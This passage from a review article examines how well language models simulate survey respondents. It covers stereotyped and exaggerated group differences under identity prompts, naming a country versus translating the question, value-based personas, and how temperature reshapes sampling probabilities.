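Several of the encouraging results came from profiles that included party and ideology, and several of the discouraging ones from profiles that didn't. Sun and colleagues included both in the profiles that closely reproduced the 2020 vote. Taday Morocho and colleagues and Ratto included neither, and found that profiles either didn't help or made results worse. These studies also differ in their models, questions and scores, so the contrast can't show that party made the difference. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of omitting traits more directly by shortening profiles, and found that removing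 a trait mainly damaged comparisons between the groups it defines. When they dropped religion along with four other fields, for example, the share of religious differences that the median model reproduced fell from 23 to 13 per cent. Leaving out party is likely to damage comparisons between Democrats and Republicans in the same way.

Including political traits does not guarantee accurate predictions, however. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* tested whether simulated respondents could predict which of its candidate questions would divide people by four traits, including race, city versus county residence and ideology. Many of these questions concerned everyday behaviour, such as how often people walk or how long they keep their windows open. The predictions failed only for ideology. In a pilot on an earlier wave of the survey, the simulated liberals and conservatives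 differed in the right direction on 12 of 32 questions, fewer than the 16 expected by chance.

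## Outsiders' stereotypes and exaggerated group differences

An identity prompt relies on what the model has learned to associate with its words. Outsiders write much of the text about any group, so a model answering as a blind person may give the answers sighted people expect of one. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) call this misportrayal in *Large language models that replace human participants*. They tested for it by asking members of a group, outsiders imitating members, and language models the same questions.

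### Text about a group and text by its members

Web text rarely states its author's race, age or disability. A blind woman who posts a recipe or complains about her landlord has no reason to mention that she is blind, so a model can't learn from her posts how blind people cook or rent. The words "blind person" appear mostly where blindness is the subject, as in news stories or advice for relatives, and outsiders may have written at least as much of that text as blind people have. A model trained to predict such text learns to associate the label with the way others write about blind people, and it draws on that association when an identity prompt contains the label.

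If Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson are right, the problem should be worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. These include non-binary people and people with impaired vision, because others comment on them a lot. They also include White Americans, because many of them regard being White as the norm and seldom mention it, so explicit mentions often come from people of other races. The argument also implies that newer models will misportray groups too, as long as developers train them to predict web text without information about who wrote it.

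### Answers from members, outsiders and models

The study covered 16 identities in the United States, defined by race, gender, race and gender combined, age, or disability. For each identity, the researchers recruited 100 members, who answered as themselves, and 100 outsiders, who answered as they imagined a member would, for a total of 3,200 participants. In the summer of 2023, they also collected 100 answers per identity and question from each of four models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, an open model whose training data excluded moralising answers.

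Everyone answered in free text. One question asked what it is like to have the identity in American society today. Two more asked for political opinions on topics where survey data showed that people with these identities tend to disagree. The race and gender portions also included annotation tasks, such as explaining whether a message is offensive.

After deleting phrases that revealed the identity, the researchers compared the answers using six measures. Two compare words and short phrases, and two compare sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Within each of these types, one measure averages over all pairs of answers and the other uses only the human answer closest to each model answer. The last two measures first place every answer on a five-point scale, for example from conservative to liberal. With four models, this gives 24 comparisons per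 identity and question.

When asked what life is like, the models gave answers that were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. On the two political questions, their answers were closer to the outsiders' in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The effect was not consistent for Black or Asian people. The annotation tasks showed no effect, because the answers barely changed with the identity.

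These comparisons detect answers like the one GPT-4 gave when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision. It wrote about not fully seeing "the images of crowds at the border", though poor eyesight has no obvious bearing on anyone's view of the matters the question covered, such as legal status and border security.

The counts need some caution. In many cases members' and outsiders' answers did not differ significantly, so in those cases it matters little which a model resembles more. The six measures also overlap, so 18 of 24 comparisons are not 18 independent confirmations.

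Some of the participants probably used a chatbot. One researcher read eight sets of 100 human answers and judged that a language model had written 8 of the outsiders' answers about being a woman and none of the members' answers. For answers about being non-binary, the counts were 6 and 2. Such answers would make outsiders look more like the models, especially on the measures that use only the closest human answer. But the numbers are small, and for men and Millennials, more of the members' answers were judged to be model-written, so chatbot use is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

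The models' answers also differed more from one identity to the next than the outsiders' imitations did, so the models exaggerated the outsiders' stereotypes as well as repeating them.

### Names instead of labels

Using a name instead of a group label might lead a model to draw on text by members of the group rather than text about them, since authors' names appear next to their writing far more often than their race does. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tried eight identity-coded names, two each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. With names such as Darnell Pierre, the answers for Black men and women often moved closer to what members had written, though not all the way, and Llama 2 was an exception for Black men. Names helped less for White men and women. They can't help for blind or non-binary people, whose identity doesn't show in a name and whom the models misportrayed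 most consistently. The instruction also changed, from speaking from a perspective to speaking "exactly like" the named person, so the names may not explain all of the improvement.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared group labels, such as "a Hispanic person", with titles and surnames, such as Ms. Hernandez, in prompts to five open models. In self-descriptions, surnames reduced the number of words, such as "heritage" or "resilience", that set a group's texts apart from those of White or male personas. They also reduced language switching. When an English prompt asked OLMo 2 32B to think of a Hispanic person, 98.8 per cent of the self-descriptions were not in English. With a surname in place of the label, nearly all were in English.

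Using names instead of labels made the models' self-descriptions less stereotyped but brought their survey answers hardly any closer to the group's real opinions. Lutz and colleagues put 100 OpinionQA questions to the same models. For the model whose answers came closest to real opinion, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.14 whether a direct instruction contained a name or a label, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Presenting the labels as questions and answers in an interview lowered the distance to 0.12, while an interview with names left it at 0.14.

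A name may reduce stereotyping simply because it gives the model very little information about the group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models by adding signs of the user's race to requests for medical, salary and legal advice. It measured how each cue shifted the answers compared with no cue. The shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.99 when the cue was a name and 0.89 when it was a label. A high correlation is desirable in these requests because the user's race should make no difference, but a pollster who simulates Black and White respondents needs the model to reproduce the real differences between them.

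A model can also associate a name with the wrong group. In tests by Lutz and colleagues, some surnames common among Black Americans led models to describe residents of France, including a history enthusiast from Paris called Mr. Jeanbaptiste.

### Caricatures and people who do not fit them

A model can also answer so much in character that the question gets lost. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, call this caricature and give two conditions for it. The answers must be recognisably different from those of an unspecified "person", and they must exaggerate the features that define the persona at the expense of the topic. To measure exaggeration, the researchers draw an axis between words typical of the topic and words typical of the persona, and calculate how far the answers lie towards the persona's end:

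$$E=\frac{c(\text{persona and topic})-c(\text{topic only})}{c(\text{persona only})-c(\text{topic only})}$$

Here $c$ is the average similarity of a set of answers to the axis. $E$ is 0 if the answers fall at the same point on the axis as an unspecified person's answers on the topic, and 1 if they fall at the same point as the persona's texts when the prompt names no topic.

In forum posts by GPT-4, the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest caricature scores. GPT-4 wrote about identity when asked to comment on computers and electronics as a non-binary person. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced the most caricature, and specific topics produced much less. Cheng and colleagues also turned Pew survey questions into open interview questions, and the answers scored about as low as posts on specific topics. This is mildly reassuring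 for pollsters, but a low score doesn't rule out stereotypes, since posts for the female persona scored low and still included one about being pleased with a new vacuum cleaner.

Caricatures are especially unfair to the many people whose views are unusual for their group. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, found that 44.5 per cent of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. The researchers built personas from one demographic trait and one opinion, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending, and asked seven models to write statements that each persona would agree with. They then used GPT-4 to check whether each statement supported the assigned opinion, and its results closely matched human raters' judgements.

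Of the political statements, 92.5 per cent supported the opinion when it was typical of the group and 75.9 per cent when it was untypical. The figures were 89.1 and 81.2 per cent for race, and 82.8 and 78.1 per cent for gender. The average drop across the three categories was 9.7 points. Although the prompt stated the opinion outright, the models sometimes wrote the opposite because it fitted the group label better.

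The strongest of the seven models, GPT-3.5, had almost no such problem with race or gender, but in politics it fell from 100 to 83.5 per cent. A current model would probably follow such a simple instruction more reliably. But most prompts for silicon samples leave out that instruction and only state a respondent's party, so the model has to infer how often such people disagree with their party.

### Party differences in current models

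Current models still exaggerate how closely people follow their party. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American respondents. In two open models released in 2026, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 1.8 times as wide as in three real surveys. In GPT-6.1 Sol, which they tested on one survey, the gap was 2.2 times as wide, and the spread within each party was only 41 per cent of the human level. GPT-6.1 Sol answered all of a respondent's questions at once, which may have made its answers more uniform, but the open models answered each question separately and also exaggerated the gap.

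The models' answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were also 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. Bang, Kim and Min explain this with an old finding from political science that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and only those who follow politics closely hold the full set that goes with a party. The models answer as if everyone followed politics closely. People who do probably also write more about it, so this stereotype may come from a group's most vocal members as much as from outsiders.

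The researchers add the missing variety to the profiles. They give each simulated person a level of interest in politics, and for the less interested ones they specify particular issues on which the person departs from the party's line. After adjusting the answers to match real results for each party, they reduced the correlation between unrelated issues to 1.10 times the human level with one of the open models. The method requires those real results, and it worked only partly with GPT-6.1 Sol.

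The exaggeration can also create divisions where there are hardly any. In US data, political leaning explains about 1.5 per cent of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but Chen and colleagues found that it explained up to 67 per cent of the variation in models' answers. They also simulated a team deciding which segment of the public to target. The models made the gaps between segments two to four times too wide and picked the wrong segment in 50 to 72 per cent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other larger models exaggerated at least as much as a model with 8 billion parameters.

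Part of the problem comes from how researchers write the profiles. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built simulated social media users from respondents to the 2020 ANES. Where a respondent had rated a politician or organisation near 0 or 100, they wrote "You hate" or "You love" and the name in the profile. On a 100-point scale, the gap between the simulated users' ratings of their own party and the other party was 15 points larger than the real respondents' gap. Deleting the love and hate statements removed the excess, but also deleting the person's party and past vote made the gap too small.

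On another question, nearly all the simulated users attributed every good trait to their own party and every bad one to the other, with or without the love and hate statements. This changed only when the researchers removed the party too. Michailidis and colleagues suspect that the profiles give politics too much weight. A survey records where people stand on an issue but often not how much they care, and a profile turns every answer into an instruction that always applies. If they are right, even a model with perfectly accurate information about Democrats and Republicans could exaggerate their differences, because the profile describes people as more political than they are.

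Models also exaggerate partisan loyalties when they generate social networks. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) compared the social contacts models generate with those people report. Several models gave Democratic voters too much contact with Democrats and Republican voters too little contact with Democrats. Larger models were no more accurate.

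It is less clear how simulated partisans react to new information. In 2019, America in One Room surveyed 526 American voters before and after they read balanced briefings and deliberated. Their hostility towards the other party fell by 0.21 on a 0–10 scale. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) gave briefings to personas with the same traits as these voters. Hostility rose by 0.50 in GPT-5.1, fell by 1.04 to 1.42 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and hardly changed in DeepSeek V3.

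The models clearly differ in how they simulate a briefing's effect on people. But hostility also fell by 0.75 in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini when encyclopedia articles on subjects such as chess and pasta replaced the briefing. If such articles shift the answers more than a political event shifted those of real voters, the size of the other shifts is hard to interpret.

### When an outsider's picture is wrong

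An exaggerated difference can still be better than none. Suppose two groups really differ by $g$ points and the model's answers for them differ by $kg$. The model's error is $|k-1|\,g$, while someone who assumes that the groups are the same makes an error of $g$. The model is therefore more accurate whenever

$$0<k<2$$

By this test, the open models that made the party gap 1.4 to 1.8 times its real size still gave a better estimate, on average, than assuming no gap. GPT-6.1 Sol made the gap 2.2 times its real size, so its estimate was worse than assuming no gap. When $k$ is negative, the model has the groups the wrong way round, and its estimate is always worse than assuming no difference.

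In the European survey that *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* used, adults aged 18 to 34 were lonelier than those aged 65 or over in all four countries, although many people associate loneliness with old age. In France, the younger group averaged 5.05 and the older group 4.06 on a scale from 3 to 9. Mistral Small 4 produced a very similar average for the younger group, 5.09, but 6.02 for the older group. It reversed the real order in France, Italy and Poland with all three prompt wordings the researchers used.

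GPT-5.6 Terra also reversed the order in Italy and Poland. In France and Sweden it got the direction right but understated the difference, with a gap of 0.23 in France instead of 1.00. DeepSeek V4 Flash got the direction right in all four countries, so not every current model repeats the stereotype.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated South Koreans with a national survey. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, the simulation got the direction of the difference right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with 10 ties. It did worse on the 39 differences that exceeded five points in the real survey, which should be easier to get right, matching 14 and reversing 19. On a divisive question about the environment, 53 per cent of real respondents aged 60 and over chose one of the two positions, compared with 49 per cent of those aged 19 to 29. In the simulation,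 people aged 60 and over supported that position least of any age group, at 32 per cent.

Hu and colleagues found that models predicted specific groups less well than the whole population on questions where groups differ a lot, but the loss was small for some categories, averaging 1.2 points for gender and 1.5 for age on their 100-point scale.

People misjudge other groups too. Cheng and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people are more likely to believe stereotypes about groups they have little contact with, and tend to generalise about groups they don't belong to. A researcher who distrusts the model and guesses a group's opinions instead may do no better.

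The few direct comparisons suggest that models exaggerate group differences more than people do. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) asked models to place the US parties on seven-point scales. The models' answers contained some truth but were more polarised than people's answers. Models also separated the identities more than human imitators did in the study by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson. Both comparisons used models that are now old, and neither covers many subjects, but they are evidence against the idea that a model merely reflects ordinary human prejudice.

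### Speaking for other people

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also object to replacing people with language models for reasons that don't depend entirely on accuracy. Outsiders have often spoken for marginalised groups and kept them from being heard. Relatives and carers of autistic people, for example, have pressed for medical treatment, while many autistic people prefer accommodations and less stigma. Researchers have also studied blindness by blindfolding sighted people, who did not behave as blind people do. Simulating a blind respondent with a model continues this practice, and the answers may be taken more seriously than a blindfolded volunteer's because they look like survey data.

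Their objection would still apply even if the models became accurate, because a survey also gives people a say in decisions about them. Once prediction is cheap, organisations may come to see surveying them as an unnecessary expense.

It is reasonable to use models to plan a survey, since their answers might remind pollsters of small groups that ordinary polls leave out because of cost. But this is a weak argument for reporting those answers as the groups' opinions, particularly since simulations do worse on the subjects where such groups have most at stake. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a comparison in which models reproduced the main results of 77 per cent of studies overall, but only 42 per cent of those on sensitive topics such as race and gender.

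Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept that researchers may want to use simulation to supplement human participants, for instance in a pilot study, or where recruiting people would cost too much or expose them to distressing material. How much harm simulation does depends on what it is used for. Simulating what it is like to be a member of a group is the hardest use to defend, because only members can answer from experience. Labelling a dataset that would be too expensive to label by hand is easier to justify, and so is using personas to collect a wider range of ideas.

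Demographic identities are unnecessary for that last purpose. The researchers asked the four models three brainstorming questions, including what harm might come from an app for renting other people's personalities. They compared demographic prompts with prompts that gave a political leaning, a Myers-Briggs personality type, a star sign or a short invented biography ("i have a cat named george"). All four models could produce their widest range of answers without being assigned a race, gender, age or disability. The biographies usually gave the most variety, though on one measure this was partly because the answers repeated details from them. The demographic prompts also produced clichés. In a reply to a friend's post, GPT-4 opened with "Hey girl!" when answering as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when answering as a White man.

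A system that speaks for a group can also start from what the group's members say. *GroupEnvoy* (2026) describes a chatbot that represents an absent group in a discussion. Before the experiment, the researchers held a session in which members of that group wrote about themselves and their experiences of the topic. The chatbot draws on what they wrote, refers to individual members, and is instructed not to agree with a proposal that contradicts what they wrote.

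## Naming a country and translating the question

A pollster who wants a model to reproduce Japanese opinion can name Japan in the prompt, translate the question into Japanese, or do both. Naming Japan specifies whose opinion the pollster wants. If the pollster only translates the question, the model has to infer this from the language, and it may instead give the same opinion it would have given in English. The two changes are easy to confuse because surveying another country normally means translating the questionnaire.

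### The first large comparison

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, tested both changes at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They built GlobalOpinionQA from two surveys that ask the same questions in many countries. Pew's Global Attitudes surveys supplied 2,203 questions and the World Values Survey 353, for a total of 2,556. For each question $q$, they read the probabilities that one of Anthropic's models gave to the answer options, $P_m(q)$, and compared them with the shares of a country's respondents who chose each option, $P_c(q)$. The similarity between model and country is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over $n$ questions:

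$$S_{mc}=\frac1n\sum_{q}\Big(1-\sqrt{JS\big(P_m(q),P_c(q)\big)}\Big)$$

The researchers first asked the questions in English without naming a country. The answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They then asked how someone from each of six countries would answer, and the answers became most similar to the real results from the country named.

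Finally, they translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish and named no country. Translation did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak each language. In Russian, its answers were still closer to opinions in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to opinions in Russia.

The two methods sometimes produced opposite answers to the same question. One survey question was whom people would trust most to stop an army or the police from killing innocent people in another country. The model chose Russia when the researchers asked how someone from Russia would answer, but the United States when they asked in Russian. Another question was whether the government should be able to prevent calls for violent protest, and 57 per cent of Turkish respondents said it should. The model gave the same answer when asked how someone from Turkey would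 respond, but when the question was in Turkish, its answer favoured free speech.

Bad translation is an unlikely explanation. The model did the translating, but native speakers rated its translations of 100 questions, with averages between 4.62 and 4.88 out of 5. A more likely cause is the model's training, which used mostly English text and feedback mostly from North Americans. The experiment tested only one model, from 2023, so it can't show whether later models respond to language the same way.

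### A higher score can hide a stereotype

The country prompts did better on average but produced some badly wrong answers. One question asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, not a moral issue, or dependent on the situation. Without a country in the prompt, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 per cent and "depends on the situation" 67.3 per cent. When the prompt specified someone from Russia, "morally unacceptable" rose to 73.9 per cent and "morally acceptable" received 0.5 per cent.

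In the real survey, about 31 per cent of Russians chose "morally unacceptable", a similar share to that in the United States, and 42.1 per cent chose "morally acceptable". The country prompt had almost eliminated "morally acceptable", the most common Russian answer. When the model explained its choice, it cited conservative views on sexuality, traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

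On this question, the country prompt may not have brought the model any closer to Russians' real answers. With the prompt, the model overstated "morally unacceptable" by about 43 percentage points, so the total variation distance from the real answers was at least 0.43. By default, it gave "depends on the situation" 67.3 per cent, but at most 27 per cent of Russians can have chosen that answer, so the distance was at least 0.40.

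The overall similarity score can still rise, because it averages over many questions and gains on some can outweigh losses on others. It can even rise on a single question while the answer turns into a stereotype. Suppose 70 per cent of a country's people call something unacceptable and 30 per cent call it acceptable. By default, a model gives these answers probabilities of 10 and 90 per cent. With a country prompt, it gives them 100 and 0. The score rises from 0.46 to 0.59, even though the minority view has disappeared, because overstating the majority by 30 points is a smaller error than understating it by 60.

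The wording may be part of the problem, because "How would someone from Russia answer?" is about one person, and the best guess about one person is the most common answer. A model that put all its probability on that answer would misrepresent the spread of opinion but get the majority right. On the Russian question, the model got both wrong. It also predicted that someone from Turkey would mostly disagree that people are better off in a free market, and cited "surveys and opinions" it had supposedly seen. Most Turkish respondents had agreed. These errors resemble the misportrayal of groups within one country, since what the model learned about Russians or Turks may come largely from what foreigners write about them.

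### Why the language might matter, and why it might not

Translating a question could in principle avoid relying on what foreigners write about a country. Most text in Japanese, for example, comes from people who live in Japan. If a model's opinions in Japanese came mainly from that text, a translated question would draw on what people in Japan say themselves.

But a model represents words with the same meaning in partly the same way across languages, which is how it can use facts from English text in a Japanese answer. Opinions can carry over too, so the model doesn't learn a separate set for each language. Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, observed that models often give answers centred on the English-speaking world even when they write in other languages. The same models gave more locally appropriate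 answers when the prompt described the cultural context, so they had local knowledge that they often didn't use when the language was the only cue.

Post-training can make this worse. If developers collect most of their feedback in English and reward one style of answer, the model may learn to give that style in every language. A model can write flawless Danish and still express American values, so better language skills would not necessarily help, as Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale point out in *Multilingual != Multicultural*.

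A language also doesn't identify a country. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, note that countries with quite different values share Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. A question in Spanish could be meant for Mexico, Argentina or Spain, and the translation doesn't indicate which.

Finally, a translated question may differ in meaning from the original. The World Values Survey includes a question on whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. The official German version refers to sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the official Arabic version to sex outside marriage. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, noticed these differences when they prepared the questions for language models. Survey respondents in Germany answered the German version, so part of the apparent difference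 between Germany and the United States on this question may come from the wording. A model given the official translation may reproduce that part of the difference even if it has learned nothing about the country's opinions.

### Separating language from country

Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that a model's values were fairly consistent within one language but could change when they asked the same question in another. To find out whether using a language brings the answers closer to its speakers' opinions, researchers have to compare the answers with survey data and vary language and country separately.

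Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested ten models from 2024 or earlier on 63 survey questions in 11 languages, pairing each language with one country or region. Some prompts used the local language and asked for the perspective of a human. Others asked for the perspective of, for example, a Turkish person, in either Turkish or English.

They also tried asking in the local language without assigning a perspective, but left those answers out of the comparison. Without an instruction to answer as a human, the models switched between answering as a person and as a machine. Asked how important leisure time was in its life, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", the latter because an AI needs no leisure. Translating a question without adding such an instruction can therefore produce answers that don't reflect anyone's opinions.

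Translating the questions changed the models' answers about as much as naming the nationality, but was less successful at moving them toward people's real answers. Some of the questions come from a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores countries on scales such as individualism. With translation alone, the models' individualism scores for the countries had an average correlation of 0.36 with the real scores. The correlation was 0.78 when the prompt named the nationality in English and 0.59 when it named the nationality in the local language. On a scale that contrasts indulgence with restraint, the corresponding figures were 0.02, 0.66 and 0.35. Across all the questions, combining the two methods worked no better than naming the nationality in English.

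Even the better method left the countries too similar on moral questions. For the acceptability of homosexuality, the standard deviation of the real country averages was 59 per cent of their mean. For the models, it was 10 per cent when the prompt was in the local language and 29 per cent when an English prompt named a nationality. All ten models, including those from China, tended towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The nationality prompts also produced some crude stereotypes. A Llama model answering as a Russian began several replies with "Comrade", and Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, described an ideal job leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields.

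Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, ran a similar comparison on four newer models, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey across 13 countries and seven languages. One version of the prompt contained only the translated question. The others added a statement that the user came from the country, an instruction to answer as someone from there, or a request to predict how someone from there would answer.

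They first measured how far the model's plain English answer was from the real distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then how much each prompt reduced that distance. A negative number in the table means the prompt moved the answers further away.

| Model | Translation only | User's country stated | Answer as someone from there | Predict someone's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
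| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Translation alone made three of the four models slightly worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which it tied with role-play. The largest improvements still removed only about a fifth of the original distance. Some distance was bound to remain because each model picked one answer, and no single answer can match a divided population.

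The country prompts helped most where the default answers were furthest from local opinion. Jordan had the largest improvement in three of the four models, and Egypt, India and China also ranked high. In the United States, Canada and Great Britain, the default answers were already close to local opinion and the prompts barely helped. They moved Qwen's answers further from local opinion in all three countries.

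Results also varied by subject, with all four models improving most on religious belief and doing much worse on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much Indians trust institutions and missed the unusually high trust that people in China report. The models probably did better on religion because the difference in religiosity between Jordan and Canada is common knowledge, while much less is written about how much people in each country trust their courts or civil service.

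Two studies found no advantage in using a model from the country in question. Wedgwood and colleagues tried models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi, and none predicted local answers better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini. The Arabic model, Jais 2, moved away from the real answers by 0.022 on average, while the four general models moved closer by between 0.036 and 0.121. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* compared small American, Polish and Chinese models. None did best on its home country, and the Chinese model did worst on Chinese respondents. But the local models in both studies were small, and their size may have hurt them more than their origin helped.

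Translating a question can also shift a model's political answers without bringing them closer to the views of the language's speakers. *Clash of Languages* (2026) estimated where a model's neutral position lay on political topics in 16 languages, and compared the differences with the values of each language's speakers in the World Values Survey. It found no significant correlation on any of 11 topics. Two languages that were far apart on one topic could be close together or in reverse order on another, so no language leaned consistently in one direction. With only 16 languages, the test could have missed a moderate relationship.

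### A study in which translation helped

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found a more favourable result. They tested eight models, including GPT-5, on 144 World Values Survey questions in ten countries. They chose countries that had run the survey in a single language, and they used the official translations. They asked each model to write percentages based on "how humans may respond", rather than give one answer.

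Translating the prompt improved the match with real public opinion in more than 82 per cent of 240 comparisons. On the OpinionQA scale, where 1 is a perfect match, the eight models' average score for China rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese. Naming China in an English prompt had almost the same effect (0.836), and doing both gave 0.859. For Germany, the score was 0.841 in plain English, 0.861 with either change and 0.877 with both. Scores were highest when the translated prompt named the country and also included its real results on five other questions, which raised Germany's score to 0.890.

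The benefit was smaller for languages that many countries share. Switching to Spanish added less than 0.01 for Argentina, Chile and Uruguay. Liu and colleagues suspect that a Spanish prompt leads the model to give the average opinion of the Spanish-speaking world.

GPT-5, the newest of the eight models, also gained little from translation in most countries once the prompt named the country. Translating the question into Chinese raised its score for China from 0.895 to 0.898, and translating it into German left its score for Germany at 0.913. Japanese and Vietnamese translations added a little over 0.02 each, but Portuguese lowered the score for Brazil by about 0.01. Translation may matter less as models get better at using the country's name.

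It isn't clear why translation worked better here than in the other studies. The wording may be one reason, since a model asked in Japanese to estimate how humans would respond can reasonably take the humans to be Japanese, while an ordinary survey question prompts its usual answer. But Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also asked for a human's perspective and used official translations. Asking for percentages may make more difference, because they can show a small shift in opinion that would disappear if the model had to choose one option.

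### Native-speaker personas and native-language answers

Telling a model in English to answer as a native speaker of Korean is cheaper and easier to check than asking in Korean. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) tested whether the two methods give the same results. They took 600 requests for advice about colleagues, friends, partners and relatives from a web forum and gave them to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one version, the model read and answered the question in one of 12 languages, and the researchers had the answer translated into English. In the other, the model read the question in English, and the researchers told it to answer in English as a native speaker of that language.

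The results differed consistently. With the native-speaker personas, the models used more words associated with friendliness and support, but their advice was less concrete and addressed the other person's feelings less. When the models had to choose between confronting someone, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as mediation or compromise, those with the persona chose confrontation more often and the less direct approach less often.

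In one example, someone's boyfriend responds to every criticism by saying he didn't mean to. In Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him that the issue was the effect of his behaviour and that the criticism was meant to help the relationship. When it answered in English as a native Korean speaker, it suggested telling him to take responsibility and stop defending himself.

The study concerns advice rather than survey answers, and it has no advice from real Koreans or other native speakers for comparison, so it can't show which version is more accurate. Translating the answers back into English may also have changed their tone, although this would not explain the different choices of action. The study does show that a persona prompt in English is no substitute for asking in the language itself, because the two can lead to different recommendations.

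### Building a country's sample from its values

Country prompts and translated prompts rely on what the model already associates with a country or a language. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) instead put information about people's actual values into the prompt.

Political scientists often place countries on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to self-expression. When the researchers asked Gemma 4 31B, an open model, to answer as a typical human, its answers fell among the Catholic countries of Europe. Naming a country in the prompt moved the answers towards that country's position, but not all the way. The 2,000 simulated respondents for each prompt were also much closer together on the map than real people from the same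 country.

To build a better sample, the researchers selected real respondents to the World Values Survey and turned their answers to the questions behind the map into short profiles. A Moldovan respondent's profile might describe someone who considers religion very important and has little trust in other people, without mentioning Moldova. The model then answered other survey questions as a person with those values. The researchers averaged its answer probabilities over many such profiles to get an estimate for the country, as with demographic profiles.

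They tried this with 12 models on the United Kingdom and nine countries at the edges of the map, such as Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden. For most combinations of model and country, this method estimated average answers more accurately than a country prompt or demographic profiles did. The improvement was greatest for countries that models usually predict badly, such as Ghana. This narrowed the gap in accuracy between those countries and the ones whose values the models already match.

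Adding nationality helped the demographic profiles a lot but made little difference to the value profiles, which suggests that the described values already supply most of what the model infers from a country's name. Prose descriptions also worked better than a list of the person's survey answers. Each profile requires a separate call to the model, but a fairly small number of profiles provided most of the benefit. The simulated answers still varied less than real ones, so the researchers widened the distributions afterwards with a correction that leaves each average unchanged.

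The method needs individual survey answers from the country, so it can extend an existing survey to new questions but can't replace one. Its test was also fairly favourable, because the questions that described the respondents and those whose answers the model had to predict came from the same survey and covered related subjects, including religion and morality. Abels and colleagues compared their results only with those of other prompts. They did not test whether the value profiles predict a country's answers better than a neighbouring country's real results would. That baseline is harder to beat, and it is free where a survey in the neighbouring country has already asked the question.

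## Temperature and other sampling settings

Sampling settings change how a program draws an answer from the model's probabilities, whereas identity prompts, country prompts and translations change the model's input text. Simulated respondents agree with one another too much, so making the draw more random seems like an easy remedy. Researchers usually do this by adjusting a setting called temperature.

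### How temperature changes the probabilities

If $p_k$ is the model's probability for option $k$ and $T$ is the temperature, the program draws from

$$\tilde p_k=\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the probabilities stay as they are. Suppose a model gives three options 97, 2 and 1 per cent. At $T=2$ the exponent is one half, so the program takes the square roots of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, which are 0.985, 0.141 and 0.100, and divides each by their sum, giving about 80, 12 and 8 per cent. At $T=0.5$ the exponent is 2, and the most likely option's share rises to 99.95 per cent. As $T$ approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely option.

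For any two options, the formula gives

$$\frac{\tilde p_i}{\tilde p_j}=\left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{1/T}$$

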